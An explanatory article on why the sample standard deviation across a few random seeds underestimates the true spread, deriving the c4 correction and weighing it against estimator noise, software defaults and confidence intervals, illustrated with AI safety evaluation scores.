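# The small-sample bias of standard deviations across random seeds, and whether AI safety evaluations should correct it with c4

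## What an error bar across random seeds reports

AI safety evaluations measure how often a model does something its developers do not want, such as helping with a harmful request, on a fixed set of test prompts. Repeating an evaluation usually changes the score, because chance affects both how a language model is trained and how it writes its answers. Researchers therefore often make between two and ten runs and report the average with an error bar, a "±" figure or a line on a chart that shows how much the results varied. The bar is usually based on the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A standard deviation computed from a handful of scores is, on average, a little smaller than the true one. If the scores follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), dividing by a constant called c4 corrects this bias. Whether safety researchers should make this correction depends on what their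 error bars are for, and papers use the same ± sign for different things.

### What a seed changes

Computers make "random" numbers by a fixed recipe, and the sequence they produce depends on a starting number called the seed. In training, the seed typically fixes things like the order in which the model sees its examples and the starting values of any newly added parameters, so two training seeds produce two different models. A sampling seed affects only the text that a trained model generates. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word fragment and drawing one, and the sampling seed fixes those draws. A setting called temperature controls how likely the less probable fragments are to be drawn. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable fragment, so in principle the sampling seed makes no difference.

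Changing the training seed can move a score much more than changing the sampling seed, so an error bar across sampling seeds alone can make a training method look more stable than it is. Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Distillation*, trained small language models on minimally corrected versions of the models' own wrong answers. Three models trained on mathematics with this method, each with a different training seed, scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on MATH-500, a test of competition problems. Changing only the sampling seed for one trained model typically moved scores on the paper's larger test sets by about 0.006.

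Which seed matters depends on the question. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) distinguishes between scoring a trained model and scoring the procedure that produced it. A company releasing a particular model wants to know how that model behaves, so variation across training seeds is irrelevant. A claim that a training method makes models safer covers all the models the method could produce, so supporting it requires several training seeds.

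Many evaluations vary both the training and the sampling at once. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on ordinary, harmless instruction data. They repeated each training run with five seeds and put 440 unsafe requests to every resulting model. At temperature zero, differences among the five models came from training alone. At temperature 0.7, sampling added further variation, and in the most extreme case the same recipe produced models whose compliance ranged from 73 to 82 percent of the requests, depending on the seed. The team also evaluated a single model five times at temperature 0.7 and judged that the results varied enough that a "lucky" or "unlucky" evaluation could change a researcher's interpretation.

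Scores can also vary between runs at temperature zero. Deshmukh and colleagues repeated evaluations at that setting with identical prompts and got slightly different scores, because the server grouped requests differently each time. This changed the arithmetic slightly, which was enough to change the model's choice between some nearly tied tokens.

### From five scores to an error bar

This invented example will be used throughout. A team trains a model five times, changing only the random seed, and gives each resulting model the same harmful requests. The shares of unsafe responses are 12, 15, 9, 14 and 20 percent. The number of runs, n, is five, and it would still be five if the team had used ten times as many requests.

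The mean is the sum of the scores divided by n, here 70/5 = 14 percent. To measure spread, take each score's distance from the mean (−2, +1, −5, 0 and +6) and square it, which gives 4, 1, 25, 0 and 36. These add up to 66. Dividing by n − 1 gives the sample variance, 66/4 = 16.5, and the square root of the variance is the sample standard deviation, s:

s = √[ Σ(score − mean)² / (n − 1) ] = √16.5 = 4.06 percentage points

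The divisor is four because the five deviations from the mean must add up to zero, so any four determine the fifth. The estimate therefore has four degrees of freedom.

Nobody observes the true standard deviation, σ, which is the standard deviation of the scores the team would get if it could train and test a model from every possible seed. It is a fixed property of the recipe and the test, whereas s depends on which five seeds the team happened to use. Another five might have given 2.5 or 6.

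The mean of 14 percent also depends on which five seeds were used, and the standard error measures how much such means vary from one set of five to another. If the runs are independent, the mean of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Since σ is unknown, researchers substitute s, which here gives a standard error of 4.06/√5 = 1.82 points. With more runs, s settles near σ, while the standard error keeps shrinking towards zero; using twenty runs instead of five would roughly halve it.

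A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range for the true mean, the average over all the runs the team could have made. Its coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval built this way would contain the true mean, though any single interval either contains it or doesn't. For a small number of normally distributed scores, the standard method is the t-interval, which extends a multiple of the standard error to either side of the sample mean. With five runs and 95 percent coverage, the multiple is 2.776, so the interval extends 5.04 points each way.

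Here is the same invented result under four kinds of bar.

| Bar | How a paper might print it | Range on a chart |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 14 ± 4.06 | 9.9 to 18.1 |
| One standard error | 14 ± 1.82 | 12.2 to 15.8 |
| 95 percent t-interval | 14 ± 5.04 | 9.0 to 19.0 |
| Minimum and maximum | 14 (9–20) | 9 to 20 |

Suppose a rival model has an average unsafe rate of 17 percent. It falls outside the standard-error bar and comfortably inside the other three. Nothing about the data has changed between the rows, and a reader who doesn't know which bar is on the page can come away thinking the two models clearly differ or thinking they are much alike. (Checking whether one mean falls inside another's bar is a poor test of a difference in any case, since the rival's score has its own uncertainty.)

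The distinction between standard deviation and standard error also affects the comparison of seeds in *Projected Distillation*. Deshmukh and colleagues report that training variation is roughly fifty times sampling variation. But the ± in their tables of sampling-seed results is a standard error, and the 0.006 for sampling variation appears to be one too. The three training-seed scores have a mean of 0.583, a standard deviation of 0.237 and a standard error of 0.137. Comparing standard errors gives a factor of about 23, which still supports their conclusion that training variation dominates.

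An estimator is a rule for turning data into an estimate, and it is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true value. An unbiased estimator can still be far off in any particular sample, and a slightly biased one can be closer most of the time. The sample mean is unbiased for the true mean, and for independent runs the sample variance s² is unbiased for σ². But its square root s is a biased estimator of σ, because the average of s over repeated samples is not the square root of the average of s².

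### What safety papers print

Four safety papers from 2025 and 2026 show how much the practice varies, though four papers cannot show how common each habit is.

*The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for steering text diffusion models, which write by refining a whole passage over many steps, away from unsafe content. On 600 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, one such model produced unsafe output 38.6 percent of the time without steering, 32.4 percent with an earlier steering method and 29.4 percent with the new one. These figures have subscripts of 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7, and the caption states that each is one sample standard deviation across three sampling seeds. A reader who mistook the 1.7 for a standard error would think the mean nearly twice as uncertain as the data imply, since the standard error is 1.7/√3, or about 1.0.

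A team with too little computing power to retrain its models may have to vary only the sampling seed. Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SHARD*, trained models to give safe but more helpful answers to sensitive questions. They lacked the compute to retrain every model from several seeds, so they kept the trained models fixed and, for two of the seven, sampled new answers to 50 prompts five times. For one of the two, a judge model preferred the new answers to the original ones in 89.4 ± 3.9 percent of cases, where the ± is a standard deviation, with a range of 85.7 to 95.9. They acknowledge that this is no substitute for retraining. A method can give steady results under resampling and still produce a very different model on the next training run, as the *Projected Distillation* scores suggest.

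A confidence interval computed from a single training run can reflect the limited number of test questions, but not how much the result would differ if the model were trained again. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) studies whether extra training on documents about good behaviour, before a model learns to follow instructions, shapes what it does later. Its models have up to 110 billion parameters, and most conditions have one seed because more training runs would have cost too much, though the team did repeat the last training stage several times on a smaller model. One of its charts shows 95 percent confidence intervals, which the paper labels as coming from evaluations of a single trained model per condition.

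| Source | What changes between runs | Runs (n) | What the bar shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yusuf and colleagues | Sampling seed | 3 (5 in one experiment) | One standard deviation |
| Fraser and colleagues | Training seed, plus sampling at temperature 0.7 | 5 | Minimum and maximum |
| Manoranjan and colleagues | Sampling seed | 5 | One standard deviation, with the range alongside |
| Baines and colleagues | Nothing, in most conditions | 1 | 95 percent interval from one trained model, in one chart |

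Error bars that span the minimum and maximum, as Fraser and colleagues draw them, show the extremes directly, but they can only widen as runs are added, so a bar from ten runs is not comparable to one from five. The c4 correction does not apply to these bars because they do not use a standard deviation.

The sample standard deviation s is undefined for a single run, because its formula divides zero by zero. Deshmukh and colleagues nevertheless list one such result as 0.020 ± 0.000, after two of the three training runs for a rival method ran out of memory. A footnote explains this, which is necessary because the entry would otherwise look like perfect agreement among three runs.

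NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, uses a checklist to ask authors which source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars and what they assumed. Authors are also asked to make clear whether each bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. With these answers, readers have most of what they need to judge whether correcting s would matter.

For n independent, normally distributed scores, c4(n) is the average value of s divided by σ. It is less than one and depends only on n, so s/c4(n) is an unbiased estimate of σ. The question is whether researchers who print s from n runs as their error bar should print s/c4(n) instead, and whether those who print a standard error or a t-interval should calculate it from s/c4(n) rather than s.

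## Why the sample standard deviation is too small on average, and what c4 does

The bias in s comes only from the final square root. The sample variance s², computed before that step, equals σ² on average for any distribution of scores, as long as the runs are independent and σ is finite.

### Why dividing by n − 1 gets the variance right

Call the true mean μ and the sample mean x̄. By the definition of variance, a score's squared distance from μ averages σ², so the squared distances of n scores add up to nσ² on average. A team that doesn't know μ has to measure from x̄ instead. This can only make the total smaller, because x̄ is the point that minimises it, and the shortfall has an exact formula:

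Σ(x − x̄)² = Σ(x − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

In the worked example, the squared distances from the sample mean of 14 add up to 66. If the true mean were 16, the squared distances from it would be 16, 1, 49, 4 and 16, which add up to 86. The difference of 20 is five times the squared distance between the two means (5 × 2² = 20).

On average the shortfall is exactly σ². The mean of n independent runs has a variance of σ²/n, so n(x̄ − μ)² averages n × σ²/n. Writing E[ ] for the average over repeated samples,

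E[Σ(x − x̄)²] = nσ² − σ² = (n − 1)σ²

and dividing by n − 1 gives s², which therefore averages σ². Baudin (2026), in *Deviating Standard Deviations*, reaches the same result by multiplying out the squares. The shape of the distribution plays no part in either proof. Giles (2013), an econometrician, stresses this point because the correction for s itself does depend on the shape.

Textbooks call division by n − 1 "Bessel's correction." David's *Early Sample Measures of Variability* (1998) traces it to Gauss, who showed in 1823 that when k unknown quantities are estimated from n observations, the right divisor for the variance is n − k. Here the only such quantity is the mean, so k is one. Gauss then recommended the square root of this variance estimate as an estimate of σ. According to David, unbiasedness in small samples was not crucial to Gauss.

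### What the square root does

Imagine a training recipe that produces a model with an unsafe rate of 10 percent half the time and 20 percent the other half. The true mean is 15 percent and every model is five points away from it, so σ is 5 and σ² is 25. A team that trains two models will get one of four equally likely results:

| Two scores | s² | s |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 20 | 50 | 7.07 |
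| 20, 10 | 50 | 7.07 |
| 20, 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **25** | **3.54** |

The average of s² equals the true variance, 25, even though these scores are far from normally distributed, but the average of s is 29 percent too low. When the team estimates the variance as 50, the estimate is twice the true value, but its square root is only 41 percent too high. When the team estimates the variance as zero, the standard deviation is 100 percent too low, so the errors that cancel when variances are averaged don't cancel for standard deviations.

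The square root is a concave function, meaning its graph bends downwards, so a straight line between any two points on it lies below the curve. Jensen's inequality is the general rule that, for any concave function, the average of the function's values is at most the function's value at the average. For the square root, the two are equal only if the quantity under the root never varies.

There is also a short proof that needs no geometry. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Applied to s, whose square averages σ², this gives

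(E[s])² = σ² − Var(s)

Since the variance of s cannot be negative, the average of s cannot exceed σ, and it is below σ whenever s varies between samples. The bias shrinks as n grows because s varies less with more runs.

Jensen's inequality shows that s is too small on average, but the size of the bias depends on the distribution. With two runs, s averages 0.707σ for the two-value recipe and 0.798σ for normal scores. No single factor could correct both, so any exact correction has to assume a distribution, and c4 assumes the normal one.

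### Deriving c4

The derivation starts from the chi-square distribution. A standard normal variable has mean zero and standard deviation one, and the sum of the squares of k independent ones follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom. For independent normal scores, the quantity

U = (n − 1)s²/σ² = Σ(x − x̄)²/σ²

has exactly this distribution, with n − 1 degrees of freedom. That isn't obvious, because U is a sum of n squares and the deviations in it are not independent. The German geodesist F. R. Helmert proved it in 1876, and David reports that English statisticians overlooked the proof for decades.

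Helmert's method amounts to replacing the n deviations with n − 1 comparisons, each setting one score against all the scores before it. If the scores are x₁ to xₙ, comparison j is

vⱼ = (j·xⱼ₊₁ − x₁ − … − xⱼ) / √(j(j + 1))

In the worked example the scores are 12, 15, 9, 14 and 20. The comparisons are 3/√2, −9/√6, 6/√12 and 30/√20, and their squares are 4.5, 13.5, 3 and 45. These add up to 66, as do the five squared deviations. Each comparison's divisor gives it a variance of σ², and the comparisons are independent if the scores are normal. Dividing the total by σ² therefore gives a sum of n − 1 independent squared standard normals.

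The next step is to find the average of √U. With k = n − 1, the chi-square density is

f(u) = u^(k/2 − 1) e^(−u/2) / [2^(k/2) Γ(k/2)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Its definition is Γ(z) = ∫ v^(z − 1) e^(−v) dv, with v running from zero to infinity. For hand calculation, it is enough to know that Γ(1) = 1, Γ(1/2) = √π, and Γ(z + 1) = zΓ(z).

To average √U, multiply √u by the density and integrate over all positive u:

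E[√U] = (1 / [2^(k/2) Γ(k/2)]) × ∫ u^((k + 1)/2 − 1) e^(−u/2) du

Substituting v = u/2 turns the integral into 2^((k + 1)/2) Γ((k + 1)/2). Most of the powers of two cancel, leaving

E[√U] = √2 Γ((k + 1)/2) / Γ(k/2)

Since √U equals √(n − 1) × s/σ, dividing by √(n − 1) and putting n − 1 back in place of k gives E[s]/σ, which is c4:

c4(n) = √2 Γ(n/2) / [√(n − 1) Γ((n − 1)/2)]

Park and Wang (2022), in *Factors for Constructing Control Limits in the rQCC package*, derive the same formula more briefly from a known expression for the averages of powers of a chi-square variable. Křen (2026), in *On the Confidence Interval of Measurement Uncertainties*, checked the formula by simulating 100,000 normal samples at each sample size, and the simulated averages agreed with it to within 0.3 percent.

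c4(n) does not depend on μ or σ, so the same table of values applies to any evaluation with normally distributed scores, whether the unsafe rate is 2 percent or 60 percent.

For two runs, the formula gives

c4(2) = √2 × Γ(1)/Γ(1/2) = √2/√π = √(2/π) = 0.798

For two scores, the bias can be calculated without the chi-square distribution. Their sample standard deviation, s, is the gap between them divided by √2. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, their difference is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ√2. So s is σ times the absolute value of a standard normal variable, and its average is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ.

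For three runs,

c4(3) = √(2/2) × Γ(3/2)/Γ(1) = ½ × √π = 0.886

The same steps give 0.940 for the five runs of the worked example, so the corrected standard deviation is 4.06/0.940 = 4.32 percentage points.

| n | c4(n) | 1/c4(n) | s is too low on average by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7979 | 1.2533 | 20.2% |
| 3 | 0.8862 | 1.1284 | 11.4% |
| 4 | 0.9213 | 1.0854 | 7.9% |
| 5 | 0.9400 | 1.0638 | 6.0% |
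| 6 | 0.9515 | 1.0509 | 4.8% |
| 7 | 0.9594 | 1.0424 | 4.1% |
| 8 | 0.9650 | 1.0362 | 3.5% |
| 9 | 0.9693 | 1.0317 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.9727 | 1.0281 | 2.7% |

With five runs, s is 6.0 percent too low on average, and correcting this requires raising it by 6.4 percent. The bias with four runs is less than half the bias with two. Baudin notes that c4 passes 0.99 at 26 runs, far more than most teams can do.

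### Shortcuts

A good approximation to c4(n) is

c4(n) ≈ 1 − 1/(4(n − 1))

Baudin derives this approximation to c4 from a series for the gamma function and recommends it for samples of 26 or more, but it also works well for much smaller samples. At five runs the approximation is 0.9375, and dividing s by it overestimates the true standard deviation by only 0.3 percent on average. The overestimate is 1.3 percent at three runs and 6.4 percent at two.

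R. M. Brugger's rule, from 1969, changes the divisor instead. It replaces n − 1 with n − 1.5 under the square root:

σ ≈ √[ Σ(x − x̄)² / (n − 1.5) ]

In the worked example, Brugger's rule gives √(66/3.5) = 4.34, and the exact correction gives 4.32. On average the rule's estimate is 12.8 percent too high at two runs, 2.3 percent at three, 0.5 percent at five and 0.1 percent at ten. These errors are roughly twice those of the other approximation. Adding 1/(8(n − 1)) to Brugger's divisor cuts the error at five runs to 0.04 percent. *The American Statistician* published several short notes on the correction between 1968 and 1971, including Brugger's and others by Cureton, Bolch, and Gurland and Tripathi. Giles recommends them as readable.

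Approximations of c4 mattered more when people looked up gamma functions in printed tables. A spreadsheet can now calculate it exactly, and GraphPad's *The SD computed from tiny samples underestimate the population SD* gives a one-line Excel formula. GraphPad's own statistics programs do not offer the correction, and the company notes that few others do. One exception is an R function documented in Kelley's *Unbiased estimate of the population standard deviation*.

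### Dividing by n, and what software does by default

A researcher who accepts a software library's default setting can easily make a larger error than the one c4 corrects. Popular Python libraries for machine learning differ in how they calculate the standard deviation by default. NumPy divides by n unless the user sets the `ddof` option to 1. pandas has the same option but sets it to 1 by default, so it divides by n − 1. PyTorch's `torch.std` also divides by n − 1 by default, through an option called `correction`.

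The five scores in the worked example therefore have a standard deviation of 3.63 in NumPy and 4.06 in pandas or PyTorch. If a paper reports "± 3.63, standard deviation over five seeds", readers can't tell which formula produced the number.

| Estimate | Calculation | Worked example | Average for normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by n | √(66/5) | 3.63 | 0.841σ |
| Divide by n − 1 | √(66/4) | 4.06 | 0.940σ |
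| Divide by n − 1, then by c4(5) | 4.06/0.940 | 4.32 | σ |

With five runs, dividing by n makes the estimated standard deviation 16 percent too low on average. Dividing by n − 1 instead recovers 0.099σ of the shortfall, and correcting with c4 recovers the remaining 0.060σ. Switching to n − 1 accounts for more than half of the total correction at every sample size. It raises the average estimate from 0.564σ to 0.798σ at two runs, and from 0.923σ to 0.973σ at ten. As n grows, the share of the correction that comes from this switch approaches two thirds.

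A team using NumPy should set `ddof=1`, which makes the divisor n − 1, before it considers c4. The University of Edinburgh's *Error bars*, a set of notes for machine-learning students, describes n − 1 as a small detail they needn't worry about. A footnote adds that anyone whose sample is small enough for the difference to matter needs more careful statistics than the notes contain. The difference matters with five seeds, because the choice of divisor changes the reported standard deviation by 12 percent.

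Combining c4 with the wrong divisor gives a wrong answer that looks corrected. NumPy's default standard deviation, which divides by n, is 3.63. Dividing it by c4(5) gives 3.87, which is lower than the uncorrected s of 4.06. The opposite mistake is also possible because sources define c4 differently. Weisstein's *Standard Deviation Distribution*, an entry on the mathematics reference site MathWorld, uses the name for the factor that corrects the divide-by-n version, which is 0.841 at five runs. Dividing the usual s by that factor would give 4.83. The correct pairings, 3.63/0.841 and 4.06/0.940, both give 4.32.

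Until version 2.0, PyTorch's option for dividing by n − 1 was a true-or-false setting called `unbiased`, a confusing name because the resulting standard deviation was still biased. NumPy's documentation states that dividing by n − 1 reduces the bias in the standard deviation but doesn't remove it. NumPy also accepts fractions for `ddof`, so setting it to 1.5 applies Brugger's rule.

### Where c4 comes from

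Factories have used corrections like c4 for most of a century. In the 1920s and 1930s the statistician Walter Shewhart developed the control chart for detecting when a manufacturing process has gone wrong. Workers measure a small group of items, often four or five, at regular intervals and plot each group's average. If a point falls outside the limits, usually three standard errors either side of the centre line, someone investigates.

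To set the limits, the factory estimates σ by averaging the standard deviations of many small groups. According to Speed's *0.886 and all that* (2013), Shewhart always divided by n, and in 1931 he introduced a factor called c2 to remove the resulting bias. Shewhart or a successor later added c4 for use with n − 1. Park and Wang report that the American Society for Testing and Materials used c2 in the 1951 edition of its manual and replaced it with c4 in the 1976 edition.

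The bias matters here because the standard deviations are averaged. With 100 groups of five, the random error in the average is a tenth of the error in a single standard deviation, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancel. The 6 percent bias remains because it lowers every group's expected value, so collecting more groups brings the average closer to 0.940σ rather than to σ. Speed calls this "arguably one of the few contexts where unbiasedness really matters".

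Leaving out c4 makes a control chart give more false alarms. For groups of five, the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* puts the limits at 1.427 times the average standard deviation, a multiplier that includes c4. Without c4 it would be 1.342, and the limits would lie about 2.82 standard errors from the centre line instead of three. A process with nothing wrong would then set off a false alarm about once in 210 points instead of once in 370. A 6 percent error in σ makes false alarms nearly 80 percent more frequent because so little of a normal distribution lies that far from the mean.

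Speed also describes how the number 0.886 can cause confusion, because two methods of estimating σ use it in opposite ways. For groups of three, quality engineers *divide* the average standard deviation by 0.886, which is c4(3). Another long-standing method *multiplies* the average gap between successive measurements by 0.886. The gap between two normal scores averages 2σ/√π, so multiplying by √π/2 recovers σ, and √π/2 happens to equal c4(3). Speed found the second method, unexplained, in the methods section of a paper on gene expression.

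Safety researchers would face the same problem as the factory if they averaged standard deviations across many evaluations. Suppose a team runs forty tests with three seeds each and averages the forty values of s to describe its typical seed-to-seed variation. If the scores are normal, the average will be about 11 percent too low, and adding more tests will not reduce the bias. Dividing each s by c4(3) before averaging removes it. This is the default method in the control-chart software that SAS's *Methods for Estimating the Standard Deviation* describes. It also works when groups differ in size, because each s is divided by the c4 value for its own group size.

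Another option is to average the variances and then take one square root. This is more precise if σ is the same in every group, and it leaves almost no bias to correct, since the pooled variance has many more degrees of freedom than any single group's variance. But if σ differs between groups, the pooled figure overstates the average σ. For example, two tests with true standard deviations of 2 and 6 points have an average of 4, while the square root of their average variance is √20, or 4.47. SAS advises that process engineers generally do not assume a constant σ, and a team comparing different safety tests would have little reason to assume one either.

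Pooling makes more sense when two training methods plausibly vary by the same amount on a single test. With five seeds per method, each method contributes four degrees of freedom, so the pooled estimate has eight. A single set of nine runs also has eight, so the factor is c4(9), or 0.969.

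## How the bias compares with the noise in the estimate

With five runs, the c4 correction raises s by 6.4 percent, but another five seeds could easily have made s a third larger or smaller. Whether the correction improves a single estimate of σ therefore depends on both how much s varies between sets of runs and how far its average falls below σ.

### How much s varies between sets of runs

The identity (E[s])² = σ² − Var(s), which shows that s is biased, also gives its scatter. For independent normal scores E[s] is c4σ, so

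SD(s) = σ√(1 − c4²)

At five runs c4² is 0.884, which gives √0.116, or 34 percent of σ.

| n | Bias of s, as a share of σ | Standard deviation of s, as a share of σ | Noise divided by bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.2% | 60.3% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 11.4% | 46.3% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 6.0% | 34.1% | 5.7 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 23.2% | 8.5 |

Extra runs shrink the bias faster than the noise. The bias is roughly σ/(4(n − 1)) and the noise roughly σ/√(2(n − 1)), so quadrupling n − 1 cuts the bias to a quarter but only halves the noise. At five runs the bias is 6 percent of σ, and a team would need about 140 runs to get the noise that low.

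Few teams will ever have as many seeds as Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021). In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, they trained models on five tasks, using 200 seeds for each source of randomness in training. Even with 200 normally distributed scores, the standard deviation has a noise of 5 percent and a bias of about 0.1 percent. They shaded a band around each line in their chart of standard errors to show how uncertain the standard deviations were.

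The international *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (JCGM, 2008) calls this noise the "uncertainty of the uncertainty" and puts it at 76 percent for two observations, 52 for three, 36 for five and 24 for ten. These figures are slightly higher than those in the table above because they are percentages of the average of s, not of σ. They also give the noise in the corrected estimate as a percentage of σ, because dividing by c4 increases the scatter and the average by the same factor. At five runs, the correction removes a bias of 6 percent and raises the noise from 34 to 36 percent of σ.

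For five runs, the whole distribution of s has a simple formula. It follows from the chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom, and it gives the chance that s is no more than x times σ:

P(s ≤ xσ) = 1 − (1 + 2x²)e^(−2x²)

Setting x to 1 gives 1 − 3e^(−2), or 0.594, so s falls below σ in 59 percent of samples. The distribution has a longer tail on the right, with its peak at 0.87σ, median at 0.92σ and mean at 0.94σ. The middle 95 percent of values run from 0.35σ to 1.67σ. If the true standard deviation in the worked example were 4 points, one team in forty would get an s below 1.4 points, and another one in forty would get one above 6.7.

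A team can estimate the noise in its own s by substituting s for σ in the formula for SD(s). *Utility-based optimization of Fujikawa's basket trial design* (2024), a protocol for comparing designs of clinical trials, derives this estimate in an appendix, along with a second version that uses s/c4 instead. In the worked example, the two estimates are 1.39 and 1.47 points. The corrected standard deviation is then 4.3 ± 1.5, though a symmetrical margin is a poor fit because the distribution is so lopsided.

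### The chi-square interval for σ

A confidence interval for σ takes account of the lopsidedness. In the worked example the squared deviations add up to 66, so the chi-square quantity (n − 1)s²/σ² is 66/σ². With four degrees of freedom, this quantity lies between 0.484 and 11.143 in 95 percent of samples. Turning the inequality round gives

66/11.143 ≤ σ² ≤ 66/0.484

or 5.9 to 136. As HELM's *Interval Estimation for the Variance* (2008), a university teaching text, explains, the interval for the standard deviation comes from taking square roots, which here gives 2.4 to 11.7 percentage points. For any five normal scores, the limits are 0.60s and 2.87s.

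The correction moves the estimate from 4.06 to 4.32, about a fortieth of the interval's width. With ten runs, the interval still extends from 0.69s to 1.83s. With three, it extends from 0.52s to 6.28s. With two, it extends from 0.45s to 31.9s, which is so wide that a team could just report both scores instead of a standard deviation.

The interval doesn't need the c4 correction, because it is computed from s² using its exact distribution. Multiplying the corrected 4.32 by 0.60 and 2.87 would give 2.6 to 12.4, but intervals computed this way don't have 95 percent coverage. Boost, a collection of C++ code libraries, includes an example program that computes the limits from the uncorrected standard deviation. *Reference Tables* (2019), from the US standards institute NIST, gives factors for a shorter 95 percent interval. For four degrees of freedom they are 0.559 and 2.567, which give 2.3 to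 10.4 in the worked example. This interval is shorter because it divides the 5 percent of misses unevenly, with σ above it in 3.8 percent of samples and below it in 1.2 percent.

### "Unbiased" is one aim among several

An estimator can also be judged by how close it comes to the truth. The usual score is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and σ, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. For an estimate of the form a × s, it is

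E[(as − σ)²] = σ²(a² − 2a·c4 + 1)

Among multiples of s, c4·s has the smallest mean squared error as an estimate of the true standard deviation. It is smaller than s, whereas the bias-corrected estimate, s/c4, is larger.

| Estimate, five runs | Worked example | Bias | Mean squared error | Chance of underestimating σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c4·s | 3.82 | −11.6% | 0.116σ² | 0.66 |
| s | 4.06 | −6.0% | 0.120σ² | 0.59 |
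| s/c4 | 4.32 | 0 | 0.132σ² | 0.53 |

The squared bias of s is 0.004σ². Removing it adds 0.015σ² of variance, because multiplying s by 1.064 also magnifies its random errors. The correction therefore increases the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) only slightly, from 0.35σ for s to 0.36σ for s/c4.

Removing the bias from a variance estimate can also make it less accurate on average. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physicists* (2016) gives the example of a uniform distribution, for which the unbiased variance is further from the true value on average. *On Bessel's Correction* (2025) reports a simulation with five normal scores and a true variance of 10. Dividing by n − 1 gave a mean squared error of 47.5, and dividing by n gave 34.4. The exact values are 50 and 36, which give the same ranking.

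Mean squared error is a questionable guide here, however, because it favours low estimates. An estimate of σ can be too high by any amount but never too low by more than 100 percent. *The Bias and Efficiency of Incomplete-Data Estimators in Small Univariate Normal Samples* (von Hippel, 2012) gives the exact errors of several estimators of σ. At five observations, the typical error is 0.35σ when dividing by n − 1, the usual formula, and 0.34σ when dividing by n, NumPy's default. NumPy's default therefore does slightly better by this standard, even though its bias is 16 percent rather than 6 percent. In a safety evaluation, an error bar that is too short is probably the worse mistake, since it makes a result look more certain than it is. The estimate c4·s is too low two times in three.

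Another aim is a median-unbiased estimator, which overestimates σ as often as it underestimates it. At five runs the median of s is 0.916σ, so s is multiplied by 1/0.916, or 1.092, and the worked example becomes 4.43. The c4 correction removes most of the imbalance, reducing the chance of an underestimate from 0.59 to 0.53. The chance falls from 0.63 to 0.54 at three runs, and from 0.68 to 0.58 at two.

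*Second order asymptotics for the number of times an estimator is more than ε from its target value* (Hjort and Fenstad, 2026) lists the divisors that result from different statistical aims. Each one divides the sum of squared deviations before the square root is taken.

| Aim | Approximate divisor | Worked example (exact factor) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squared error for σ² | n + 1 | 3.32 |
| Maximum likelihood (the σ that makes the data most probable) | n | 3.63 |
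| Least squared error for σ | n − 1/2 | 3.82 |
| Unbiased for σ² | n − 1 | 4.06 |
| Unbiased for σ | n − 3/2 | 4.32 |
| Median-unbiased | n − 5/3 | 4.43 |
| Unbiased for the logarithm of σ | n − 2 | 4.65 |

The last row suits someone who considers an estimate of twice σ as bad as an estimate of half σ. Hjort and Fenstad instead count how often the estimate misses σ by more than a small fixed percentage when it is recalculated after each new observation. The divisor n − 5/6 gives the fewest misses in the long run, but this result is for long sequences and doesn't show which divisor is best for five seeds.

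### Pernot and Berthet's simulation

Pernot and Berthet (2022), in *Comparison of recent estimators of uncertainty on the mean for small measurement samples*, compared the corrected and uncorrected estimates with six alternatives. They were addressing a dispute over how to revise the measurement guide, so they estimated the standard error, s/√n, rather than σ. The two differ only by the fixed factor √n, so the percentage errors are the same for both.

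They simulated 10,000 samples of four measurements, and another 10,000 of forty, from each of four distributions. All four distributions had a mean of zero and a variance of one: the uniform, which has no tails; the normal; the Laplace, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails; and Student's t with three degrees of freedom, whose tails are so heavy that its kurtosis is infinite. With four measurements the true standard error is 1/√4, or 0.5. These are the results for normal data:

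| Estimator of the standard error (target 0.5) | Mean | Root mean square | Too low | Within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s/√n | 0.463 | 0.502 | 60% | 33% |
| s/√n, divided by c4 | 0.503 | 0.545 | 53% | 32% |
| Brugger's rule, adjusted for kurtosis | 0.508 | 0.550 | 52% | 32% |
| Half the half-width of a 95% t-interval | 0.738 | 0.799 | 24% | 21% |
| Bayesian, no outside information | 0.803 | 0.870 | 19% | 18% |
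| Bayesian, mild prior | 0.603 | 0.614 | 19% | 56% |
| Bayesian, strong prior | 0.550 | 0.554 | 19% | 82% |
| Bayesian, prior with upper and lower bounds | 0.538 | 0.543 | 38% | 77% |

As expected from theory, the corrected estimate has the right mean, while the uncorrected one has the right root mean square (the square root of the average squared estimate) because s² is already correct on average. Dividing s by c4 makes the variance too high on average, by 18 percent with four measurements and 13 percent with five. Pernot and Berthet point out that the measurement guide adds variances, and they question whether an unbiased standard deviation is of much use there. The same doubt applies to a safety researcher who adds the squares of two error bars to find the uncertainty of a difference.

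The correction hardly changes the chance that a single sample gives a good estimate. With five runs, s falls within a factor of 1.2 of the true standard deviation (between 0.417 and 0.6 if the true value is 0.5) in 38 percent of samples, compared with 37 percent for s/c4.

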